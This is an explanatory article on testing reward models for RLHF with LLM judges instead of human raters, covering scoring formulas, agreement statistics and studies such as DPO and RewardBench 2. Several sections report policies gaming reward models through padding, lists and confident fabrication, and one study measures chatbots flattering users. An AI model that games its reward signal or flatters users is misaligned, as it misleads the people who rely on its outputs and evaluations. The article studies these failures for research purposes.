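# Language models as stand-ins for human raters in the evaluation of preference models

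## Preference models and the human judgments they are meant to predict

A preference model, often called a reward model, is a language model trained to predict which of two AI responses people would prefer. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, and the response with the higher score is the one it predicts people will prefer. Developers use these scores to train a second language model, the policy, which writes the responses that users read. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it has been a common stage in chatbot development since OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022.

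A preference model is meant to predict people's judgments, so researchers can find out whether one is better than another by asking people. They often use a strong language model instead. A large language model (LLM) prompted to grade or compare responses in place of a human rater is called an LLM judge.

### How people's comparisons become data

A rater usually reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Developers ask for comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Both answers may be wrong, since the chosen one only has to be better than the other. Raters often mark their choice on a five- or eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce this to A or B before training, so strong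 and weak preferences count the same.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA built one of the largest open collections of human preference judgments. More than 6,400 people took part, and three to five of them independently rated each pair of responses. Raters chose a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could search the web but could not use language models. Under the guidelines, they were to look for adequate comments and an established coding style in programming tasks, and to mark down answers in the wrong language in tasks in languages other than English. For each pair, the team kept the three ratings closest to one another. They discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged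 them. This left 40,476 pairs.

A labelling protocol sets out who rates, by which criteria and in which format. Criteria are the qualities a rater looks for and the weight each one carries when they conflict. A rubric is a written version of the criteria given to the rater. Protocols vary widely. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 raters in five countries were told to rank responses by their own preferences, values and interests, with no external rubric. A preference model fitted to that dataset and one fitted to NVIDIA's could both be right even though they would predict different judgments.

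Some of the protocol's effects are not specified in the guidelines. In NVIDIA's data, ratings for general, scientific and programming tasks cluster around −2 and 2, while ratings for multilingual tasks cluster around zero. Different companies managed the two groups of raters. Wang and colleagues suspect that one company trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to express stronger preferences. They add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the responses closer in quality.

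### From comparisons to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other.

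Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take an example from the public PRISM dataset in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as Lambert's book. A user asks who the South African president is. One response names Jacob Zuma, who had left office. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the rater prefers it. Suppose a half-trained preference model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5 (the numbers are invented). The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. The model in effect predicts that about 82 in 100 raters would prefer the Ramaphosa answer.

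Training adjusts the model to maximize the probability it gives to the choices raters made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Here the rater chose Ramaphosa and the penalty is 0.20; it would have been 1.70 had the rater chosen Zuma. Each choice changes the gap between the two scores by an amount proportional to the probability that the model gave to the other outcome, so a choice of Ramaphosa widens the gap in proportion to 0.18 and a choice of Zuma narrows it in proportion to 0.82. These changes cancel out when 82 raters in 100 choose Ramaphosa. In practice, the model is an ordinary language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced by one that outputs a single number.

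The basic formula depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 10 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. A response that scores 2 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. The formula also assumes that all raters share one scale of quality. If half the raters strongly want short answers and the other half strongly want long ones, the fitted scores come out equal, just as they would if nobody cared about length. Liu and colleagues describe extensions that give each rater a reliability parameter or a personal scale, but these raise the question of whose preferences the model should estimate.

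### How the scores steer a policy

Developers use the finished preference model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that scored well. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because without it the policy tends to find responses that score well without being good. The second use, best-of-n, draws n responses to the same prompt and keeps the one the preference model scores highest, without changing the policy.

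Both uses search for high-scoring responses, so a flaw in the preference model becomes a flaw in the policy. Suppose that one response in ten contains confident invented detail, and that the preference model wrongly scores such responses above all others. Best-of-4 returns a flawed response whenever at least one of the four is flawed, which happens 34% of the time, compared with 10% for a single draw. For best-of-16 the figure is 81%. This can happen even if the preference model is highly accurate on ordinary pairs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that earlier experiments with best-of-n found that real performance first rises and then falls as n grows, which is usually called overoptimization. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the policy changes as it learns, and it may come to write kinds of responses that were rare in the comparisons people labelled. Liu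 and colleagues list the typical symptoms as repetition, padding and exaggerated style.

Not every error does damage, however. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which responses gain probability during reinforcement learning. A wrong score on a response the policy almost never writes has next to no effect. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help, because policies tend to settle on mediocre responses they already write often, and the low score steers them away from those responses. The proofs hold for a much simplified policy with a single prompt. In experiments with real language models, accuracy measures that weight each error by its likely harm usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

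So a preference model's accuracy on labelled pairs is an incomplete guide to what it will do in use. A more direct test is to let each of two preference models steer a copy of the same policy and compare what the copies write. The comparison is summarized as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one system's response is preferred to the other's. If raters prefer the first policy's response on 290 of 500 prompts, its win rate is 58%. Many researchers count a tie as half a win. Either human raters or an LLM judge can choose the preferred responses.

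### Where preference models and LLM judges overlap

The standard distinction between preference models and LLM judges is where their criteria come from. A preference model learns its criteria from thousands of comparisons and outputs only a number. An LLM judge is given criteria in its prompt, typically as a rubric, and outputs a verdict, often with reasons. The judge's criteria can therefore be changed with a new prompt, without the new data and training a preference model would need, although any biases from the judge's own training also affect its verdicts.

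In practice, preference models and language-model judges overlap. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model picks the better of two responses, and its picks become the training data for a preference model. Wang and colleagues used their human comparisons to train both ordinary scoring models and generative ones, which write out their assessments much as a judge does. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that draw on stored facts about their users, builds a hybrid in which a language model rates each pair of responses on about a dozen features and a logistic formula, fitted to users' choices, weights the features. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tests both kinds of system on predicting which of two research hypotheses a scientist had rated higher.

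A preference model and a language model judge differ in their roles in an evaluation, not in their underlying technology. The evaluation tests the preference model, using the judge in place of a human rater.

### Why people are the yardstick, and why researchers replace them

Human grading has its authority here for a simple reason. A preference model is a forecast of human choices, and one checks a forecast against the thing forecast. A calculator could show a rater's arithmetic to be wrong, but no instrument can show that people prefer something other than what they prefer. (It can show that they chose carelessly, or under a protocol that nobody intended, which is a different complaint.)

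One reason to replace human raters with language models is that human judgments take time and money to collect. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), evaluators of chatbot conversations needed just under a minute on average for a single judgment, and about six minutes when they also explained their reasoning aloud. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), simply choosing between two long answers to a hard question took 419 seconds. At that pace, a test on 500 prompts with three raters per prompt takes about 175 hours of rater time. At $14 an hour, the rate paid to participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the wages are about $2,400.

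Most teams could afford that sum for one test, but they need to run many. Comparing forty combinations of training data, settings and values of n takes about 7,000 hours of human reading and costs close to $100,000, not counting recruitment fees or the extra cost of hiring raters with a degree in the subject. Buying preference data on a larger scale is slower still. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one, with deliveries spread over six weeks and much of the early material unusable. A language model can judge 1,500 comparisons in minutes, so a researcher can grade every variant the same afternoon.

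Evaluations that use language models are also easier to repeat. Another laboratory can run the same judge with the same prompt for as long as the model's owner keeps that version available, but it can't reassemble the same raters in the same state of mind. Language models also tend to agree with one another. On 300 sampled prompts in *TaP* (2025), they agreed more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for human raters. This agreement doesn't show that their judgments are correct, since several models may share a mistake.

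People's own verdicts are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side in 51 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better". The sample is small, and a second verdict of "about the same" counted as a miss, so not every miss was a reversal. Still, the 68% figure implies a limit on how well anyone could predict these verdicts. If each verdict is an independent draw between two options, a person who picks the favoured response 80% of the time will repeat a verdict with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is 0.68. Under that assumption, even a perfect forecaster would match these people's verdicts at most 80% of the time, and less if some pairs were clearer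 than others.

Noise of this sort is a poor reason to replace human raters, because random errors average out as more raters are added. A judge with a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, keeps that bias however many comparisons it makes, so a larger sample only makes the wrong estimate look more certain. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) lets the judge's probability of preferring one answer over another differ from the target population's, and shows that a preference model fitted to the judge's verdicts as though they were human can drift away from the population's preferences.

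The same distinction applies when an LLM judge's verdicts serve as a test. A win rate from human raters estimates how often people prefer one system's responses, while a win rate from an LLM judge estimates how often that judge prefers them under a particular prompt and rubric. The judge's win rate is cheap, quick to obtain and easy to reproduce, and it may be close to the human one. But a judge can agree with people on most pairs and still disagree with them on the pairs that distinguish two preference models, or it can apply criteria that the raters did not use.

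## How the language model takes the rater's place, step by step

Evaluating a preference model requires human judgment at three points, and researchers now often use another model at each. The first is labelling the test pairs used to measure the preference model's accuracy. The second is comparing the responses that the preference model selects, or that a policy writes after training on its scores. The third is judging, in experiments on overoptimization, how good the responses really are as their scores rise. A prompted LLM judge usually does the labelling and comparing. In overoptimization experiments, researchers mostly use another preference model, called the "gold" model, and treat its scores as the ground truth.

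### Labelling the test pairs

A test item consists of a prompt and two or more responses. A human rater or a language model reads them and marks one response as the best. The preference model then scores every response, and its accuracy is the share of items on which the marked response gets the highest score. Researchers who rely on this figure assume that the intended raters would have marked the same response, and that the test responses resemble those the preference model will score in use.

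Current benchmarks rely much less on simple human votes. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,865 items for *RewardBench 2*, most of them built on real users' prompts. In nearly all categories, each item has one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The source of the labels varies by category. For factual accuracy, two language models judged each response independently, and the team kept a label only if both agreed. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a short program checked whether the response complied. For mathematics, the team took a majority vote over the answers and then checked every item by hand. To get off-topic answers, they had a language model alter the user's prompt slightly and counted replies to the altered prompt as wrong. They verified this last method but did not read most of the individual items it produced.

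Labels of this kind are cheap to produce and often correct, especially where a program can test the answer. But the agreement rule for factual accuracy discards the cases where the two language models disagree, which are probably the harder ones, and keeps any case where both make the same mistake.

### Judging what the preference model selects or trains

Here the judge receives a prompt, some written criteria and a response from the steered system, usually alongside a response from a rival or a baseline. It returns a preference or a score, and the researcher combines these into a win rate or an average. This is harder than labelling test pairs, because the responses include ones that exploit the preference model's errors. If the judge shares one of those errors, such as favouring padded answers, padding raises the win rate.

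*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. Each of its questions comes with a list of points that one user wanted an answer to cover. A small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, wrote sixteen answers per question, and each of six preference models picked one. A larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, then judged whether the chosen answer covered the user's points. The team treated these verdicts as the ground truth about which preference model was best, and did the same for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

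The team checked the judge against human ratings on 2,830 pairs of responses, and its preference agreed with the ratings 97.5% of the time. But the team had built those pairs to differ, with one response written to cover the user's points and the other written to avoid them. Human raters gave the two kinds about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 on that criterion. Sixteen answers by one small model to one question probably differ much less, so the check is little evidence of how well the judge separates them.

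### Declaring a model's scores to be the truth

Finding where overoptimization begins requires measuring real quality at many stages of optimization and for many preference models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, considered human labels too expensive for this, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter preference model in place of people in two roles.

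The gold model first labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller preference models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and called them proxies. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the policy's outputs with the gold model, treating this score as their true quality. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

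The team fitted formulas to these curves. They measured how far the policy had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and wrote d for its square root. For best-of-n the divergence depends on n alone:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The gain in gold score over the starting policy then follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

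where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 (the values are invented). Best-of-16 gives a d of 1.35 and a gain of 0.99. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d reaches 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. By 60,000 responses it has slipped back to 1.16. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, so it was a real prediction and not only a fit.

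All of this assumes that a proxy departs from the gold model in much the way an ordinary preference model departs from people, and there are reasons to doubt that. The gold model and the proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture, which may make the gold model easier for a proxy to learn from than people are. The gold labels also contained no noise, whereas human raters typically agree on only 60 to 75% of pairs. Later experimenters have flipped a quarter of the gold labels to imitate this disagreement. More fundamentally, such an experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so if the gold model overrates confident fabrication, a policy that fabricates more confidently counts as an improvement.

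Using a language model as the rater allows experiments that nobody could run with human raters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and drew up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest attainable gold score grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

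Some researchers now check their gold models against other models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) used two gold models, built on different model families, and found that their scores correlated at 0.925. An LLM judge agreed with the gold scores on 87% of the pairs it decided. Such checks can reveal the quirks of a single model. In this case, the gold model built on Qwen rated Qwen's responses slightly more favorably than the other did. But the checks can't reveal a preference that all these models share and people don't.

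In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) instead trained their gold model on human votes. They used 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit and counted the story with more votes as the preferred one. The model matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They point out that people wrote these stories, so the result doesn't establish that the gold model is reliable on stories a policy writes after optimization.

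### One evaluation from 2023, from start to finish

In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) tested whether a preference model works better if it breaks quality into parts, using both an LLM judge and gold models. They prompted a language model to rate each response from 1 to 10 on thirteen features, including helpfulness, factual accuracy, readability and sufficient detail. They then fitted a logistic regression to human choices to give a weight to each feature and to the response's length.

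One version took its ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and another from Flan-T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters. For comparison, the team trained Flan-T5-XL in the standard way, to output a single score directly. The human choices came from two public datasets. HH-RLHF holds conversations with an AI assistant, collected by Anthropic, and SHP holds Reddit posts and replies. The team sampled 20,000 examples from each.

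The policy was Flan-T5-Large, a smaller model from the same family, with 780 million parameters, used without further training. It generated sixteen responses to each prompt, and a preference model scored them all. The highest-scoring response was then compared with one drawn at random from the same sixteen. If the preference model had chosen at random, its choice would have won about half the time.

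Claude 2, an Anthropic model, was the judge. Its prompt asked it to rate the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail of the two responses, give each an overall score from 1 to 10, and explain the scores. Language models tend to favour the response they read first, so the team showed each pair in both orders and averaged the scores. They ran the procedure ten times for every preference model except the GPT-3.5 version, for which they ran it once. In an appendix, they added for reference an existing preference model of the standard kind, which other developers had trained on much more data.

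| Preference model | Win rate on HH-RLHF (standard error) | Win rate on SHP (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, rated by GPT-3.5 | 0.810 (single run) | 0.672 (single run) |
| Compositional, rated by Flan-T5-XL | 0.742 (0.034) | 0.580 (0.045) |
| Standard, same Flan-T5-XL | 0.588 (0.030) | 0.564 (0.037) |
| Reference, standard with more data | 0.829 (0.050) | 0.619 (0.060) |

The fairest comparison is between the two models built on Flan-T5-XL, which had the same data. On HH-RLHF the compositional model leads by 0.154, more than three times the standard error of the difference if the two estimates are independent. On SHP it leads by 0.016, which could easily be due to chance. The GPT-3.5 version did better on both datasets, but with one run each it is hard to say how much of that was chance.

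The team chose Claude 2 because it had taken no part in rating the features. If GPT-3.5 had both rated the features and judged the winners, the version based on its ratings might have won simply because those ratings matched the judge's preferences. This problem is close to what researchers now call preference leakage, in which a judge favours models trained on data from itself or a related model. The separation was not quite complete, since Anthropic made both Claude 2 and one of the datasets, HH-RLHF. That could have raised all the win rates on that dataset, but it gives no obvious advantage to one method over another.

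All four qualities named in the judge's prompt are also among the thirteen features, and this overlap is harder to dismiss. In the GPT-3.5 version, the three features with the largest weights on HH-RLHF were helpfulness, sufficient detail and factual accuracy. The Flan-T5 version still reached a win rate of 0.707 when the team had it rate only helpfulness, far above the standard model's 0.588. A language model asked about helpfulness may pick better responses than one trained on a modest number of comparisons, or Claude 2, when asked about helpfulness, may tend to agree with any other model asked nearly the same thing. The win rates alone can't separate these explanations. The reference model is some evidence against the second, because it scored 0.829 without rating any features.

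The separate gold-model experiment involved no judge. Go and colleagues treated one reference model for each dataset as the truth and used it to relabel the training data. They trained each kind of preference model on the new labels, then raised n as far as 256 and measured whether the gold score rose along with the proxy's own. A rank correlation of 1 means the two always rose together. For the standard model it was 0.665 on HH-RLHF and 0.057 on SHP, so on SHP a higher proxy score was almost no indication of a higher gold score. The Flan-T5 version reached 0.926 and 0.928. The GPT-3.5 version reached 0.997 and 0.981, but to save computation the team tested it only up to n = 16, where overoptimization has had little chance to appear.

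No person compared any of the responses, which Go and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Their figures show that on HH-RLHF, Claude 2, prompted in this way, preferred the compositional models' picks to random responses more often than it preferred the standard model's picks to random responses. The gold-model experiment also shows that the compositional scores tracked another preference model's scores for longer. We don't know how often people would have agreed with Claude 2. They may have agreed often, because the policy was weak and some pairs were easy. In one of the paper's examples, a response to a question about what one can create with Java programming is the single word "Robots". Judging two competent long answers from a current model is a different task. The win rates also don't show which preference model's picks would win in a direct comparison, since each model's picks were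 compared only with random responses.

### Why accuracy on test pairs is a weak guide to the policy

Generating responses and judging them takes more work than computing accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, and training a policy takes far more. For best-of-n, accuracy alone is a fairly good guide to the results. Malik and colleagues had 113 preference models each choose among sixteen responses on seven sets of tasks, most of them with checkable answers in areas such as mathematics and programming. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with their results on these tasks.

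The results were different for reinforcement learning. The team used 17 preference models to train the same policy, an open model called Tulu 3 8B, which initially averaged 54.1 over nine sets of tasks. Very poor preference models produced poorer policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on the preference data.

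Results also fell sharply when the preference model and the policy had different origins. Preference models built on Meta's chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, often failed to improve the Tulu 3 8B policy at all, even though Tulu and Meta's chat model descend from the same base model. Some of these preference models had top scores on the benchmark. A mismatch between the prompts used to train the preference model and those used to train the policy also hurt results, though less. Accuracy figures could not have revealed this, because the benchmark tests the preference model on its own and the effect depends on the policy it is used to train.

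*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker case, comparing two generative preference models, which write out their reasons before choosing. Qwen3-14B scored 87.9% on RewardBench 2 and RRM-32B scored 88.5%, and they were as close on two further benchmarks. The team then used each model to train the same policy. The scores the policy received rose steadily in both runs, but its results on outside tests improved under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B.

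Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the written reasons. A preference model can choose correctly on irrelevant grounds. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly, and the model correctly picks the more sympathetic reply but gives its bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write lists. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference explanations and did the matching, so this account of the collapse is less certain than the collapse itself. However, preference models that the team trained to give matching reasons produced better policies, which gives the account some support.

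A more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues trained two kinds of judge on their gold model's labels, one that reasons before its verdict and one that answers at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed test pairs at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered at once produced policies with a higher peak when scored by the gold model. In one comparison, training a reasoning judge raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. Its policy peaked at a rating of 803 (computed from pairwise wins, as in chess) and then fell to 501, below the 542 that the untrained judge's policy had reached by the same step.

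That ranking depends on the gold model, and the choice of gold model may have favored the judges that came out ahead. Like them, it answers immediately, and the team trained it by the same method, so some of the judges' advantage could come from this similarity. When the team repeated a small part of the study with a different judge in place of the gold model, the result was inconclusive.

Some errors do more harm than others, as Shang and colleagues described, and the policy drifts during training. The labels are probably a factor too. When language models supply them, a preference model can gain accuracy by learning the labelling model's habits.

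Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by having people both label the benchmark and judge the policies trained with the preference models. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 pairs labelled by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. A second part, on tasks such as mathematics and programming, checks answers automatically. To find out which measurements predict a good policy, the team had each of nine preference models score sixteen responses by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. They used each model's scores to form pairs of better and worse responses, then trained a separate copy of Llama on each model's pairs. They put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes from users who didn't know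 which model was which.

In the votes, the best of the nine policies scored 1216 and the worst 1172, with margins of error of about 10 points either way. The original Llama model, with no further training, scored 1178, so four of the nine preference models, including the largest at 340 billion parameters, had not measurably improved it.

Accuracy on the human-labelled pairs predicted these scores better than any other measurement the team tried, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench, the standard benchmark of the time, correlated negatively with these scores. So accuracy can be informative when the labels come from the same kind of people who will judge the policy. The evidence is thin, however, because with only nine models the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team chose the best predictor after looking at many. The team also cautions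 that it used a single base model and a training method that works from a fixed set of responses. Reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps producing new responses, may require different things of a preference model.

The link looks weaker still for answers tailored to individual users. Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts the ranking of preference models better than earlier benchmarks do, but the rank correlations are 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With six preference models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

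Developers have begun to add their own human checks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, introduced a family of preference models that led seven benchmarks. Most benchmark labels come from synthetic or automatic methods, so the team also measured how often its models agreed with human judgments on a private set of pairs. The best model in the main series, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o used as a judge.

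The version with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 70.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 70.4 for GPT-4o. The order was reversed for agreement with people, with GPT-4o at 74.3%, Claude at 72.1% and the small model at 71.0%, so choosing among the three by benchmark average would have meant picking the one that agreed with people least.

Even this check is not wholly independent. The pairs were the company's own, and if its annotators labelled them under the same protocol as the training data, its models had an advantage. The training-data protocol let annotators consult language models as long as they made the final decision themselves. The check also covered only the preference models. The team then used those models to train policies, which it evaluated on Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and WildBench. In all three, an LLM judge scores the responses.

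## What agreement with human raters shows and does not show

Most researchers who use an LLM judge defend the choice by citing its agreement rate, the share of items on which the judge and a human rater give the same verdict. The best-known figure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), which found that strong judges such as GPT-4 picked the same chatbot answer as a person about 80% of the time, roughly as often as two people did. A researcher who would have accepted one person's verdict on each pair therefore seems to lose little by accepting GPT-4's.

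Language-model judges have since agreed with people about as closely on other tasks. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots break rules meant to stop users from growing too attached to them, such as rules against flattery and against claiming to have a body or hobbies. Six annotators from the research group, two per response, decided whether each of 90 responses broke a given rule. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 88.9% of the time.

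An average like this can hide low agreement on a particular rule. In a second study, with 20 new responses for each of nine rules, the judge agreed with annotators 82.2% of the time overall, while annotators agreed with one another 86.7% of the time. For invented personal details, the judge's agreement was slightly higher than the annotators', at 97.5% against 95%, but for flattery it was 70% against 90%. Estimates from 20 responses are rough, but two judges from other companies had even lower agreement on flattery, at 65% each. The overall figure would mislead a developer worried mainly about flattery.

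Agreement between people is also a less demanding standard than it sounds. Noise in people's verdicts limits how often any judge can match them. If two people agree on 80% of pairs, that limit is about 89% when every pair is equally clear, but 80% when people are unanimous on 60% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. So a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time may be at the limit or about nine points below it.

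### Agreement rate and kappa

Two raters will agree on some items by luck, especially if both nearly always give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two raters would agree if each gave verdicts at random but in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. In the first EUDAIMONIA study, kappa was 0.71 between judge and annotators and 0.76 between annotators, so chance accounts for little of the agreement.

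The table below shows three invented cases. In each, a person and an LLM judge compare a new system's responses with an old system's on 100 prompts, without ties.

| | Balanced errors | One-sided errors | Lopsided contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer the new system | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Only the person prefers the new system | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Only the judge prefers the new system | 10 | 0 | 10 |
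| Both prefer the old system | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 52% | 48% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.62 | −0.11 |
| New system's win rate, by the person | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| New system's win rate, by the judge | 60% | 40% | 90% |

With balanced errors, the person and the judge each prefer the new system on 60 prompts. Chance agreement is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48 ≈ 0.58. In the lopsided contest, both choose the new system 90% of the time and would agree on 82% of prompts by chance. The judge's win rate there is exactly right, but it misses all ten prompts on which the person preferred the old system.

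The judge with one-sided errors has the highest kappa of the three, and it gets the result of the contest wrong.

### How far the win rate can be off

The possible error in a win rate follows from the two kinds of disagreement. Write b for the share of prompts on which only the person prefers the new system, and c for the share on which only the judge does. The prompts on which both prefer it count equally towards both win rates, so they drop out of the difference:

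judge's win rate − human win rate = c − b

1 − agreement rate = c + b

The error in the judge's win rate for a system is the difference between two shares of the comparisons: those where only the judge prefers that system and those where only the human raters do. The disagreement rate is the sum of these shares, so the error can't be larger than the disagreement rate. With 80% agreement, the win rate can therefore be wrong by up to 20 points in either direction. The error reaches 20 points only if the judge favours the same system in every disagreement, and it is zero if the disagreements balance. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa shows which system the judge favours when it disagrees with the raters.

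This matters because preference models often have similar win rates. To guarantee an error below 5 points, a judge would need to agree with people on more than 95% of comparisons, which is more often than people usually agree with one another. A high agreement rate is therefore not enough to show which of two similar models people prefer. Researchers who have collected human verdicts to check a judge can measure its error directly, without collecting more data, by comparing the human win rate with the judge's on the same items.

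Many evaluations compare two policies with a common baseline, in which case the judge's errors may partly cancel. If the judge understates both policies' win rates by 10 points, the gap between them is still correct. If it understates one and overstates the other, the gap is off by the sum of the two errors, which could in principle reach 40 points when the judge agrees with human raters 80% of the time on each policy.

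### GPT-4 and the volunteers, 2023

The human study published with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), one of the most widely used training methods, shows one-sided errors. DPO trains a policy on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate preference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compared it with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm of the time, on summarizing Reddit posts. GPT-4 provided the judgments for most of the paper's win rates, and about 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, were recruited to check them.

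The volunteers saw a post and two summaries and chose the one that better covered the most important points. GPT-4 judged the same pairs under two prompts. The plain prompt asked nearly the same question the volunteers answered. The other also asked which summary was more concise, because the team had noticed that GPT-4 chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did.

One summary in each pair came from PPO at its best setting. The other came from DPO, from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries without preference training, or from PPO sampled much more randomly.

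| Opponent of PPO | Win rate, people | Win rate, GPT-4 plain | Agreement, plain | Win rate, GPT-4 concise | Agreement, concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58% | 47% | 70% | 54% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned on summaries | 43% | 27% | 77% | 32% | 79% |
| PPO, more random | 17% | 13% | 86% | 12% | 85% |

When comparing DPO outputs with PPO outputs, two volunteers agreed with each other only 65% of the time, less often than GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers under either prompt. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable proxy for people, and the agreement rates support that conclusion. But under the plain prompt, GPT-4 chose PPO's outputs more often than DPO's, while the volunteers more often chose DPO's.

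The published figures show how the disagreements between GPT-4 and people were split, if we ignore ties, which made up about 1% of judgments. Per 100 judgments, people chose DPO 58 times, GPT-4 with the plain prompt chose it 47 times, and the two disagreed 30 times. For the totals to differ by 11, people must have chosen DPO and GPT-4 its opponent in 20.5 of those disagreements, and the reverse in the other 9.5. GPT-4 therefore disagreed with people on 35% of the 58 judgments where they chose DPO, but on only 23% of the 42 where they chose the opponent.

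With the concise prompt, the same calculation gives 18.5 missed wins (32%) and 14.5 missed losses (35%). GPT-4 made more errors in total, but they nearly cancelled out. A researcher choosing between the prompts by agreement rate would have picked the plain one and got the wrong winner. They would have made the same choice using kappa, which is roughly 0.41 for the plain prompt and 0.33 for the concise one.

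The sample was modest, with 272 judgments on the DPO pairs. The plain prompt's 11-point shortfall is more than three standard errors if the judgments are independent. Most pairs had two volunteer judges, so the judgments are not fully independent and the shortfall is somewhat smaller in standard errors, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Chance could easily explain both the concise prompt's 4-point shortfall and the difference between the two agreement rates.

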